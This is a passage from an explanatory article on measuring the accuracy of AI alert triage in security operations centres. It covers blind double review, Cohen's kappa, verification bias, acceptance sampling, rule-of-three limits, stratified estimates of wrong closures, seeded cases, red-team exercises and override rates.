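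Two people then review each alert independently, without seeing the AI verdict or the earlier decision. The alert record has to be prepared first, because an AI-written summary or a note that somebody disabled the account would reveal what was decided. Reviewers also need to run their own searches, or they will miss whatever the AI failed to look up.

Whoever establishes the right answer also needs to know the organisation. Fifteen of the alerts that the university's AI labelled uncertain matched the default address of a tunnelling service. Analysts closed them as benign because they knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices. A hired outsider probably couldn't have decided whether the alerts were benign.

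Having the AI check its own work is cheaper, but it can make the verdicts worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested two methods in which an AI reviews its decision in the same context in which it made it. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. The other corrected 25 and turned 132 into errors. In AIDA, a separate AI judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and introduced no errors. The judge could see the decision it was reviewing, so this result supports using a separate reviewer but is not evidence for hiding the decision from it. Even a separate AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the first AI if both run on the same model. Five existing approaches in that study ran on the same model, and four of them dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches had returned no records.

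When the two reviewers disagree, a more senior analyst reads both sets of reasons and decides, still without seeing the AI verdict. *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for labelling the technical traces of attacks in 50 threat reports. Two junior analysts labelled each report independently, and a senior analyst with seven years' experience settled disagreements. The analysts did part of the labelling with an AI tool's help. A SOC should avoid this when the purpose is to score the AI, because the labels will tend to move towards the AI's answers.

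Reviewing 100 alerts twice, at 15 minutes per review, takes 50 hours before any adjudication, so a SOC can only do this for a sample of alerts.

Reviewers cannot determine the right answer for some alerts, perhaps because the logs have expired or nobody can identify a computer's owner. They should mark these "undetermined", and the SOC should keep them in its figures. Among the invented SOC's 1,000 alerts, the AI caught 8 of 10 attacks. If reviewers cannot determine whether three other alerts that the AI called harmless were attacks, its recall is between 62% (8 of 13) and 80% (8 of 10). If the SOC left those three out, it would report only the higher figure.

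### Sound decisions and lucky ones

A reference verdict draws on everything learned since the decision, so a reasonable decision can count as wrong. Suppose an analyst at the invented SOC checks another foreign login. The employee is travelling in that country, the login came from her own laptop with a code from her own phone, and nothing unusual followed, so he closes the alert. A week later, she reports that a thief had both devices at the time of the login. The closure is wrong according to the reference verdict, although it was sound given the evidence the analyst had.

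Suppose a colleague closes a similar alert at the end of his shift without opening a single log, and the employee turns out to be on holiday. He was right to close it, but his decision was unsound, because with the same habit he would also have closed the alert about the accounts clerk.

When 99 alerts in 100 are harmless, careless closures nearly always turn out well. A team that looks only at outcomes could therefore take a very long time to notice a careless analyst or AI. To judge whether a decision was sound, a reviewer should look at the evidence saved at the time, write down what she would have done, and only then find out what happened. If she learns the outcome first, the warning signs will seem more obvious than they were.

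The distinction also affects what the team does next. Retraining the analyst who closed the stolen-laptop alert would not help, but giving staff a faster way to report thefts might. Agyepong, Cherdantseva and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight analysts and four SOC managers for *Towards a Framework for Measuring the Performance of a Security Operations Center*, and proposed the quality of an analyst's analysis as a performance measure alongside times and counts. A soundness review is one way to quantify that quality.

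### How far the reviewers agree

The SOC should measure how often its reviewers agree before adjudication settles their differences. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of alerts on which the reviewers gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

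Suppose two reviewers judge 100 alerts that the invented SOC had escalated, so attacks are common among them.

| | Reviewer B: malicious | Reviewer B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: malicious** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Reviewer A: harmless** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 85 alerts, so $p_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "malicious" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of alerts and "harmless" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Then

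$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

With only 100 alerts, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84. Intervals can be much wider. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Its weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.20 with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data could not rule out that the rankings agreed only by chance.

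When attacks are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost every alert, and a single changed judgment can shift it sharply. Suppose the same reviewers judge 100 alerts from the ordinary queue. Both call one alert malicious, A alone flags one more, B alone flags two, and they agree that the other 96 are harmless. They agree on 97% of alerts, but two people who call almost everything harmless would agree on 95% by chance, so kappa is only 0.39. If B changes her mind about the one alert they both flagged, agreement falls to 96% and kappa to −0.02.

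The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. The reviewers flagged four alerts between them and agreed on only one, which is hard to see from the 97% figure. But a kappa that depends so heavily on one alert is of little use, and the SOC should publish the four counts next to it. It can get a steadier estimate by testing reviewers on a set with many more attacks, such as escalated cases or seeded cases (test cases with known answers). It should not compare kappas between sets with different shares of attacks.

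Low agreement between reviewers undermines every measure that relies on the reference verdicts. For example, an AI might judge all 1,000 alerts correctly, including the 10 attacks. If the reviewers wrongly label just 1% of the 990 harmless alerts as malicious, the reference verdicts will contain about 20 attacks, and the SOC will report a recall of about 50% because the AI flagged only 10 of them. Reviewer errors can also inflate recall. If the reviewers miss the same two attacks as the invented SOC's AI, its measured recall rises from 80% to 100%, and high agreement between the reviewers would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

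Disagreement often means that the criteria are vague. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading the output of language models changed their criteria as they worked, partly because they kept seeing new kinds of bad output. A practice round helps. Two of Banstola's researchers coded 30 tickets independently, compared their answers and settled the definitions before coding the other 78. They reached a kappa of 0.965 on those 78, but they were coding how analysts had edited the AI's reports, which is much easier than deciding whether activity was malicious.

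### When the right answer changes

Reviewers who agree on an alert today may judge it differently next quarter. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), which used alerts from a large company's SOC, gives the example of a known sign of attack that analysts must escalate until the company blocks it at the edge of its network, after which they can safely dismiss the same alert.

They also measured how quickly triage instructions go out of date. For each of four types of alert, an AI wrote instructions based on 100 earlier alerts and then applied them to 150 later ones. On alerts about access to stored credentials, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, though the AI still caught every attack. One detection rule produced more than 90% of the alerts in both periods, but the software that triggered it had changed. In the later period, 88% of the harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in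 the earlier one. Using the instructions, the AI handled 87.5% of familiar programs correctly but only 47.4% of new ones.

This looks more like a change in the alert mix than the drift in the SOC's standards that Chen and colleagues describe, because the old verdicts about the old programs would still be correct. The blocked sign of attack is a real change in criteria, but they offer it as an illustration and do not measure how common such changes are.

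Their reference labels were analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate, which they say reflect one company's tolerance for risk and not a universal truth. Scoring an AI against such labels measures how closely it matches the team's decisions, including the mistaken ones. If analysts could see the AI's verdicts when they made those decisions, the AI would partly be scored against its own output.

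Each reference verdict needs a date and the version of the criteria used to reach it. If investigators discover in May that an alert closed in March was an attack, the March verdict was wrong, and the SOC should correct it and recalculate March's figures. If the SOC blocks a malicious address in April and stops escalating alerts about it, the March verdicts on those alerts were right under March's criteria and should stand. Overwriting them would count correct escalations as false alarms. To compare two versions of the AI across such a change, reviewers can judge one batch of alerts under the new criteria and score both versions against those verdicts.

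### Choosing a baseline

Whether 80% recall is good depends on what the analysts would have achieved without the AI. General figures for human performance are a weak substitute for that baseline. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that its AI agent detected 97.1% of the attacks in a benchmark and compares this with 85–90% for experienced analysts, a figure it attributes to "SOC operational data". Those analysts worked under time pressure with incomplete information, and differences between the cases may account for an unknown part of the gap. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) called measuring how a SOC responds to a changed process "an open and critical challenge", and it is still hard to do well.

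Records from before deployment are the easiest baseline to obtain, if they exist. The university SOC had no system that logged when an analyst began a ticket by hand, so the researchers had to ask analysts for estimates. One analyst estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, then took a median of 20.6 minutes with the assistant. The assistant either saved a little time or more than doubled the time per ticket, depending on which tickets the analyst used it for.

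Good records can still mislead if the mix of alerts changes. Suppose the invented SOC's analysts catch 90% of phishing attacks and 60% of attacks that use stolen logins. In the quarter before deployment, the SOC faces 50 of each and catches 75 of the 100. In the next quarter, a phishing campaign changes the mix to 80 phishing attacks and 20 attacks using stolen logins, and the SOC catches 84. Recall has risen by nine points although nobody's judgement has improved. Comparing each type of alert separately removes this error, but it does not account for new staff, better logs or the possibility that the SOC bought the AI after an unusually bad quarter and would have recovered anyway.

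A SOC can avoid the problem of changing alerts by running the AI on live alerts without showing anyone its verdicts, so that the AI and the analysts judge the same cases. The AI can still gain a false advantage if it runs an hour later, when it may have evidence the analyst lacked, or if it can read the ticket, where the analyst's notes may reveal her conclusion. A hidden trial also measures only the AI, not how analysts behave once they can see its verdicts, so it could not have detected the over-reliance that Microsoft found in its phishing trial.

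Random assignment can measure how seeing the AI's verdicts affects analysts. For each alert, the software randomly decides whether to show the analyst the verdict and records this choice in an extra field. Since one attack often raises several alerts, the SOC should give related alerts the same assignment. Otherwise an analyst will use what they learn from an assisted alert on a related unassisted one, and the AI's effect will look smaller than it is.

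Assigning whole shifts is simpler to run. But if the AI is on for more night shifts, the difference between night and day staff will look like an effect of the AI, so the SOC should randomise nights and days separately. Analysts may also leave awkward alerts for the next shift if they know it will have the AI. One large attack can fill a shift with alerts, so the precision of the result depends more on the number of shifts (270 in a quarter, at three a day) than on the number of alerts (45,000).

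The rarity of attacks limits all of these designs. If 1% of the invented SOC's alerts come from attacks, there will be 450 such alerts each quarter, or 225 in each group. Even if reviewers found them all, and each came from a separate attack, the margin of error on the difference in recall between the groups would be about seven percentage points either way, so a real improvement from 80% to 85% could easily be mistaken for chance.

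## Estimating how many attacks were closed as harmless

People investigate the alerts that a SOC escalates but seldom look again at those it closes. A SOC can estimate how many of its closures were wrong, without identifying every one, by reviewing a random sample of them. *SOC metrics that matter*, a guide from the vendor Prophet Security, calls the rate of wrong closures "notoriously challenging to measure". Its reason, that a team able to calculate its errors would not have made them, applies to individual alerts rather than to the overall rate.

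### Why ordinary records overstate recall

In the earlier count of 1,000 alerts at the invented SOC, the AI flagged 8 attacks and wrongly cleared 2, so the true recall is 80%. If nobody rechecks the cleared alerts, the SOC records only the 8 attacks the AI caught, and recall appears to be 100%. If one of the missed attacks later does visible damage, the recorded recall drops to 89% (8 of 9).

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy, which determines whether they have cancer.

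| | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal scan** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| **Normal scan** | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the other nine-tenths have cancer at the same rate, the scan missed about 50 cancers in total, and its recall is 67 of 117, or 57%.

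This correction only works if the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. In a SOC, the closed alerts that get a second look are mostly ones somebody had reason to doubt, so scaling up from them would overestimate the number of wrong closures. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts avoids this.

The second look also has to be as thorough as the investigation of an escalated alert. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers took the absence of any later sign of a clot as evidence that there had been none. A SOC uses a similarly weak test when it treats a closure as correct because nothing bad seems to have happened since.

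Figures from the security vendor Intezer suggest that a weak test can miss many infections. The Hacker News' *One missed threat per week* (2026), a promotional article, reports that Intezer scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The computers' protection software had already marked 51% of those infections as "mitigated". A reviewer who relied on that label would have counted the closures as correct. However, Intezer sells the scans, and the article doesn't explain how the company chose the 82,000 alerts.

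Two other Intezer figures are easy to confuse because one is a share of incidents and the other a share of alerts. Schonberg's *Alert fatigue is costing you*, a post on the company's site, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, and that 1.9% of such alerts on computers and servers were real incidents. The Hacker News mixes up the two kinds of share when it calculates 54 missed threats as "one percent" of a typical company's 450,000 yearly alerts. One percent of those alerts would be 4,500, and 54 makes sense only as 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents.

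If each of those incidents came from one alert, about 1.2% of alerts were real. A system that closed every alert as harmless would then have been right nearly 99% of the time, slightly above the 98% verdict accuracy the article reports for Intezer's AI.

### Expel's daily inspections

Acceptance sampling lets factories judge large batches without checking every item. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defects in the sample. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the usual sampling tables to US military procedures of the 1940s. The International Organization for Standardization adopted them in 1974 as ISO 2859 and published the third edition of Part 1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026.

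To use the tables, a team chooses an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO describes as the highest average percentage of defective items the team would accept. It also chooses an inspection level, which sets how much the sample size increases with the lot size. The tables then give the sample size and the number of defects at which the lot fails.

Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, applied this to security work. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes three daily lots: about 500 alerts, 30 investigations and two or three incidents. Software draws 20 alerts at random from the day and night shifts. An inspector works through a check sheet for each alert and corrects and records any defects. The day's lot fails if there are more than four defects.

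Inspectors using this method found that analysts were investigating alerts from Amazon's cloud service in different ways, so Expel automated the steps. They also found many defects in reports that analysts typed by hand, so Expel automated the two most common kinds of report.

These were common faults in how people worked, and a sample of 20 is good at finding those. It is much worse at finding wrong closures. If 0.5% of closures are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least one is

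$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. The chance that it contains five or more, enough to fail the lot, is about one in 20 million. Even if a fifth of the alerts had a defect, the lot would pass on 63% of days.

The limit of four may be a misprint. Peters and Hencinski also give it for samples of five investigations and three incidents, and a sample of three incidents cannot contain more than four defective ones. They may have meant an AQL of 4%, which the tables would convert into a smaller number of permitted defects for each sample size. A stricter limit would make the check more sensitive to ordinary faults, but a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong closure on nine days out of ten.

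They also use General Inspection Level I, which requires the smallest samples of the three general levels, and advise newcomers to start with it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last military version of the tables, makes Level II the normal choice and reserves Level I for cases where "less discrimination is needed". It sets a minimum sample of 125 for an AQL of 0.1%. Even a sample of that size gives weak protection on any single day. If the SOC allowed no errors in the sample, a lot in which 0.5% of closures were wrong, five times the AQL, would still pass 53% of the time.

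The standard is designed for a long series of lots. Under the military version, an inspector moves to tightened inspection after two failures in five or fewer consecutive lots, and stops accepting lots based on samples if five fail under tightened inspection. A SOC can't return a bad batch of closures to a supplier, so it needs its own rule for what to do after a failure, such as rechecking every closure of the same type from that day.

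ISO's requirement to treat each production process separately matters more for AI than it did for Expel's analysts. If the hypothetical SOC's AI closes 400 alerts a day and its analysts close 50, a combined sample of 20 will include about two of the analysts' closures, too few to judge their work. A new version of the AI is arguably a new process, and clean reviews of the old version are weak evidence about it.

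### Quality checks at other vendors

Dropzone AI cites the same standard for its own quality checks, in an article by Andrew Jerry, who used to work at Expel. Its analysts periodically audit samples of the AI's investigations and track precision and recall as rolling averages, weighted by alert type so that a change in the mix of alerts doesn't look like a change in quality. Measuring recall is a clear improvement on Expel's check sheet, but the article gives no sample size or results, and it doesn't explain how the analysts find enough missed attacks to calculate recall. Jerry likes rolling averages because a sudden spike in errors won't distort the long-term picture, but they can hide a spike after a software update that customers need to know about. He says Dropzone also watches short-term changes after each update.

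Intezer publishes more detail. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says that its analysts review a random 5% of all alerts every week and add customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He claims 95% confidence with a margin of error below 2%. A 2% margin is too wide for estimating how many attacks were missed. For the invented SOC, which closes 40,500 alerts a quarter, it amounts to 810 closures, more than the roughly 450 attacks the SOC correctly escalates in that time.

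Reviewing a fixed percentage of alerts also doesn't ensure a precise estimate, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of alerts reviewed. Five percent of a week's alerts at the invented SOC is 175. Across all of Intezer's customers, it may be many thousands, which would give a good estimate for Intezer as a whole but a poor one for any single customer. The calculation should exclude customers' ratings, because people rate the alerts they happen to look at, and they seldom look at closed ones.

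Tevet reports that Intezer's AI escalated 3.81% of alerts in 2024, and The Hacker News puts the more recent figure below 2%. Without recall for both periods, a customer can't tell whether the AI improved or began closing more attacks as harmless.

Expel, Dropzone and Intezer each describe a method, but they are describing their own practice to possible customers, and none mentions an outside check. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) gives no method, and its text calls the same 99.93% a "benign alert closure rate". If that means the AI closed 99.93% of harmless alerts, the figure doesn't measure how many attacks it missed.

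### How many reviews a rare error needs

Expel's daily sample of 20 alerts would be more useful for finding wrong closures if the SOC combined the results across days instead of passing or failing each day on its own. Over a 90-day quarter, the sample comes to 1,800 alerts. If 0.5% of closures are wrong, reviewers should find about nine of them, and the chance that they find none is roughly one in 8,000.

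Reviewers may find no attacks among the closed cases they check. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same situation in surgery, where some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no complications. It recommends a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30.

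The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If a share *p* of closures is wrong, the chance that *n* random reviews find no error is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The next table applies this to the invented SOC's 40,500 closures. The hours again assume two 15-minute reviews per alert.

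| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong closures at that limit | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (exact figure) | about 5,600 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 405 | 150 hours |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 68 | 900 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 1,500 hours |

To show that no more than one closure in 1,000 is wrong, a SOC needs about 3,000 reviews that find no errors, which would occupy three full-time analysts for the whole quarter. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.16%. Even if one closure in 2,000 were wrong, half the rate the SOC is trying to rule out, the SOC would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 3,000 reviews.

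Few SOCs can do this every quarter. They can build up the total over a year if the AI and the alerts stay much the same, or accept a looser limit for alerts where a missed attack would do little harm.

### A worked estimate

A SOC can make better use of its reviewers through stratified sampling, which means dividing closures into groups by risk and sampling each group separately. Suppose that in one quarter the invented SOC closes 40,500 of its 45,000 alerts. It escalates the rest, and investigators confirm that 450 of those were attacks. It classes 4,500 of the closures as higher-risk because they involved administrators' accounts or important servers, or because the AI had reported low confidence. Reviewers then conduct blind reviews of 300 randomly chosen closures from each group.

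| | Higher-risk closures | Other closures |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong closures found | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated wrong closures in the group | 45 | 0 |
| 95% range | about 9 to 130 | 0 to about 360 |

Three errors in 300 is 1%, and 1% of 4,500 is 45. For the other group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, or 360 of the 36,000. On the point estimates, recall is

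$$\frac{450}{450 + 45 + 0} \approx 91\%$$

If the second group is at its upper limit, recall is

$$\frac{450}{450 + 45 + 360} \approx 53\%$$

A manager who reported only the first figure would leave out the possibility that the SOC closed as harmless nearly half of the attacks it received alerts about.

The estimate of 45 is also uncertain because it is based on three alerts. If the second group contains no wrong closures, the range of 9 to 130 wrong closures in the first group gives a recall between 78% and 98%. Setting both groups to their upper limits would give 48%, but that is too pessimistic because both samples would have to be unlucky together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds pessimism in this way. A joint calculation that starts by treating every error rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of about 420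 wrong closures in total and a recall of 52%. This is close to 53% because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second group.

The higher-risk group is the better place for the SOC to look for missed attacks, because reviewers find one there for every 100 alerts they read. If the SOC wants to know its recall, it should read more of the ordinary closures. If reviewers read 3,000 of those instead of 300 and still found no errors, the upper limit on missed attacks among them would fall from 360 to 36. The pessimistic estimate of recall would then rise from 53% to 85%, an improvement that further reviews of the higher-risk group could not produce.

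The SOC must also estimate wrong closures separately for each group. If it pooled the samples, it would find three errors in 600 reviews, apply that 0.5% rate to all 40,500 closures, and report about 200 wrong closures and a recall of 69%. The pooled sample overrepresents higher-risk alerts, which make up half of the sample but only a ninth of closures. The military standard avoids this problem by sampling each part of a lot in proportion to its size, but then only about 67 of the 600 reviews would come from the higher-risk group, and the SOC would probably find one wrong closure or none among them.

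Each alert in the second sample stands for 120 closures. If the reviewers had found a single wrong closure there, the estimated number of wrong closures in the group would have risen from 0 to 120, and recall would have dropped from 91% to 73%. Cronin and Vickers found that a single case can have a similarly large effect in medicine. In their scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also cite a study of a home test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected recall of 100% because the definitive examination found no missed cases among the patients who received it. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

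Their simulations show that the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of missed cases found than on the share of people checked. They simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true score of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance at separating the sick from the healthy and 1 is perfect. When a tenth of the patients had the definitive examination, the corrected scores mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, a range about as wide as a fully checked study of only 100 patients would give. Checking 60% of the patients narrowed the range to between 0.71 and 0.79. But when they checked 60% in a way that found almost no missed cases, the range was as wide as when they checked a tenth. A real study of heart scans had found 32 missed cases, and its estimate would have moved by only about three percentage points if the number had been 25 or 40. If 1% of closures were wrong, a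 SOC would need to review about 3,000 to find 30 wrong ones.

Each sampled alert affects the estimate so much that undetermined cases and reviewers' mistakes matter too. If two of the 300 ordinary closures remain undetermined, the SOC can't assume the sample contains no wrong closures. Counting both as wrong would raise the upper limit for the group from 360 wrong closures to about 750. Reviewers may also miss attacks, which the SOC can check by slipping known attacks into the batch they review. If they recognise 16 out of 20, they are finding about 80% of wrong closures, and the estimate of 45 should be closer to 56.

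Alerts also arrive in clusters. One intruder can set off ten alerts, and if the SOC closes nine and escalates the tenth, it has made nine wrong closures but caught the attack. The SOC should therefore report recall for attacks as well as for alerts. Clusters also make the ranges in the table too narrow, because three wrong closures from one intrusion are weaker evidence about the whole group than three from separate intrusions.

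### Seeded cases

A random sample of closures contains very few attacks, so the SOC can instead place a chosen number of seeded attacks in its normal workflow. If it seeds 50 attacks over a quarter and escalates 45, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Getting this figure doesn't require reading thousands of harmless alerts or debating which cases were attacks.

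The result applies only to attacks like the seeded ones. The easiest way to write a realistic case is to copy a past attack and change the names and dates, but a SOC can only copy attacks it knows about, which are mostly the ones it caught. Suppose the SOC has always missed attacks that use stolen session cookies (the small files that keep somebody logged in). No such attack will be in its archive or its test, so recall on the seeded cases will be higher than recall on real attacks. Adding cases from other organisations' published incidents reduces the problem but carries a different risk, because the AI's training data may include accounts of those attacks.

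Cases written for a test can also be too tidy. They tend to contain every clue an analyst would need, whereas an analyst investigating a real attack has to work with missing logs and partly explained activity by employees.

Analysts may recognise the tests from clues such as an account created the day before, a computer called TEST-04 or a suspicious login every Monday at ten, and then take more care than usual. An AI may also react to these clues. It may flag an account for having no history, which would inflate its recall. Or it may close the alert because the activity comes from the company's own testing software, which would count as a miss even though the verdict was arguably right. At the end of the quarter, the SOC can check whether the tests are recognisable by asking analysts to pick out the seeded cases from a mixed list. If they do much better than chance, the SOC should not trust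 the score.

The SOC must also stop the tests from causing harm. Someone outside the shift should keep the list of seeded cases, prevent containment of real accounts, and remove the cases from the SOC's ordinary figures afterwards.

### Red-team and purple-team exercises

Both sampling and seeded cases start from alerts, so neither can show which attacks never raised one. A red team can, because its members simulate attacks on the organisation's real systems, usually without telling the SOC, and record everything they do. In a purple-team exercise, the attackers and defenders work together, trying one technique at a time and checking what the monitoring software recorded.

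MITRE's *New book guides security operations center operators in enhancing digital defenses* lists such attacker emulation among the strategies of a good SOC. Musku (2026), in *Evaluating SOC Effectiveness Using Detection Coverage and Response Metrics*, also prefers detection claims that a team has tested by emulation. The NCSC's Chismon suggests simulating attacks to measure time to detect.

Suppose a red team uses 20 techniques against the invented SOC. Twelve raise an alert, and the SOC escalates nine of those alerts and closes three.

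- Monitoring detected 60% of the techniques (12 of 20).
- Triage had a recall of 75% on the alerts (9 of 12).
- The SOC acted on 45% of the techniques (9 of 20).

These figures are easy to confuse. Nexus SecOps' *SOC Metrics & KPIs Quick Reference*, an unsigned web guide, defines recall as the share of real attacks that generated an alert and calls anything above 90% good. By that definition, an attack counts as detected even if someone then closed the alert as harmless. A SOC needs the second figure to check an AI it bought for triage, and the third to know how safe the SOC itself is.

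The three alerts that the SOC closed are also useful despite being so few, because reviewers can use the red team's log of what really happened to see which evidence the AI or the analyst lacked. In the CISA exercise described earlier, someone who read only the closed ticket would have had no reason to doubt the false-positive verdict.

Red-team exercises include too few attacks to measure recall precisely. Catching nine of twelve attacks is consistent with a recall anywhere from 43% to 95%, and even that range assumes the attacks are independent. In practice they are steps in one intrusion, so an analyst who recognises one step will look harder at the next, while one who dismisses the first may never look at the rest. The result also depends on which methods the red team favours, and the same SOC will do worse against a skilled team that works slowly to avoid detection than against a hurried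 one.

Purple-team exercises cover more techniques, but they are a poor test of judgement when the defenders know what is coming and when. They are good for checking whether a detection rule works and whether the logs contain enough evidence. To test triage, the SOC can save the alerts and logs from an exercise, mix them with ordinary alerts, and run them through each new version of the AI. This takes little effort and allows direct comparison between versions. After several rounds, however, engineers will have adjusted the AI to pass these tests, and its score will rise faster than its recall on new attacks.

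### Reopened cases

A SOC sometimes learns of a wrong closure without looking for one, such as when a customer reports stolen data or responders trace an attack back to an alert that somebody closed months earlier. These cases are more realistic than tests because they are actual attacks that the production system missed. The SOC can collect them just by linking each reopened case to the original closure.

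Closures later found to be attacks also set a minimum for the number of wrong closures. If the hypothetical SOC finds no errors in its sample of ordinary closures, but 12 closures from that group later turn out to be attacks, the group contains at least 12 wrong closures and probably no more than about 360. The SOC should not scale up the 12, because they were found through damage or luck, not random sampling.

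These discoveries come late. Suppose the SOC wrongly closes 60 attack alerts in the first quarter and another 60 in the fourth. By the end of each quarter, it has discovered 6 of that quarter's errors, and after a year it has discovered 24. At the end of December, its records will show about 24 errors for the first quarter and 6 for the fourth. A chart of those figures would make the AI look four times as reliable in the fourth quarter, although the actual number of errors was the same.

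To avoid this, the SOC should assign each reopened case to the quarter in which it closed the alert, and compare quarters by the errors discovered within the same time after closure, such as 90 days. That comparison is fair only if the SOC keeps looking equally hard for missed attacks. A new threat-hunting team, which searches old records for signs of intruders, will reopen more cases in its first few months even if the AI is making fewer mistakes. If the SOC cuts that team, or deletes its logs after 30 days instead of 90, reopenings will fall even though the missed attackers are still in the network.

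## Interpreting override rates

Reviewing closed alerts takes hundreds of hours a quarter. A manager who wants a quicker sign of whether analysts are checking the AI can get the override rate from the decision record in minutes. It is the share of AI verdicts that analysts changed:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{AI verdicts that an analyst changed}}{\text{AI verdicts that an analyst saw and decided on}}$$

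The override rate is the percentage of AI verdicts that analysts change, out of those they had a chance to change. Suppose a SOC's AI closes 400 of a day's 500 alerts by itself, and analysts see its verdicts on the other 100 and change 5 of them. The override rate is 5%. Dividing by all 500 would wrongly give 1%, because nobody had a chance to override the 400 closures. The SOC should also leave out alerts on which the AI gave no clear verdict. It should count changes to recommended actions separately, because an analyst can agree that a login is malicious and still decide not to disable the account.

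Even with the right denominator, the override rate can leave out the strongest disagreements. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues let analysts choose whether to use the assistant on each ticket. An analyst who distrusted it on some kinds of ticket could work those tickets without it, and the override rate would not include them.

### What high and low rates can mean

An override rate of 1% is excellent if the AI is wrong about 1% of alerts and analysts catch every mistake, but alarming if the AI is wrong about 10% and analysts accept nearly everything.

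A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The AI may perform poorly, or the analysts may distrust a good one. The analysts may also be applying different rules from the AI, as with the university tickets about traffic that the firewall had already dropped. Sometimes the AI lacks one relevant fact. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* includes a SOC manager's account of a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. A SOC with that problem would record overrides every night until somebody told the AI about the backups.

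Researchers who study AI advice in other fields often report the agreement fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of decisions that match the system's. When there are only two possible verdicts, it equals one minus the override rate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on how people use AI advice, eight of which reported the fraction. They object that this measure does not show whether people were right to agree.

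### Two teams with the same override rate

To interpret its override rate, a SOC has to split decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the analyst accepted its verdict. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. Suppose two hypothetical teams each receive 1,000 AI verdicts of "malicious" or "harmless", of which 50 are wrong, and each team overrides 50 verdicts.

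| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong AI verdicts corrected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Right AI verdicts rejected | 10 of 950 (1.1%) | 45 of 950 (4.7%) |
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left in the final decisions | 20 | 90 |

The AI alone would have made 50 errors, so Team A removed 30 and Team B added 40. The general rule follows from two definitions. The AI's accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right and accepted plus the share that were right and rejected. The final accuracy is the share that were right and accepted plus the share that were wrong and corrected. Subtracting one from the other gives

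$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = \text{correct overrides} - \text{wrong overrides}$$

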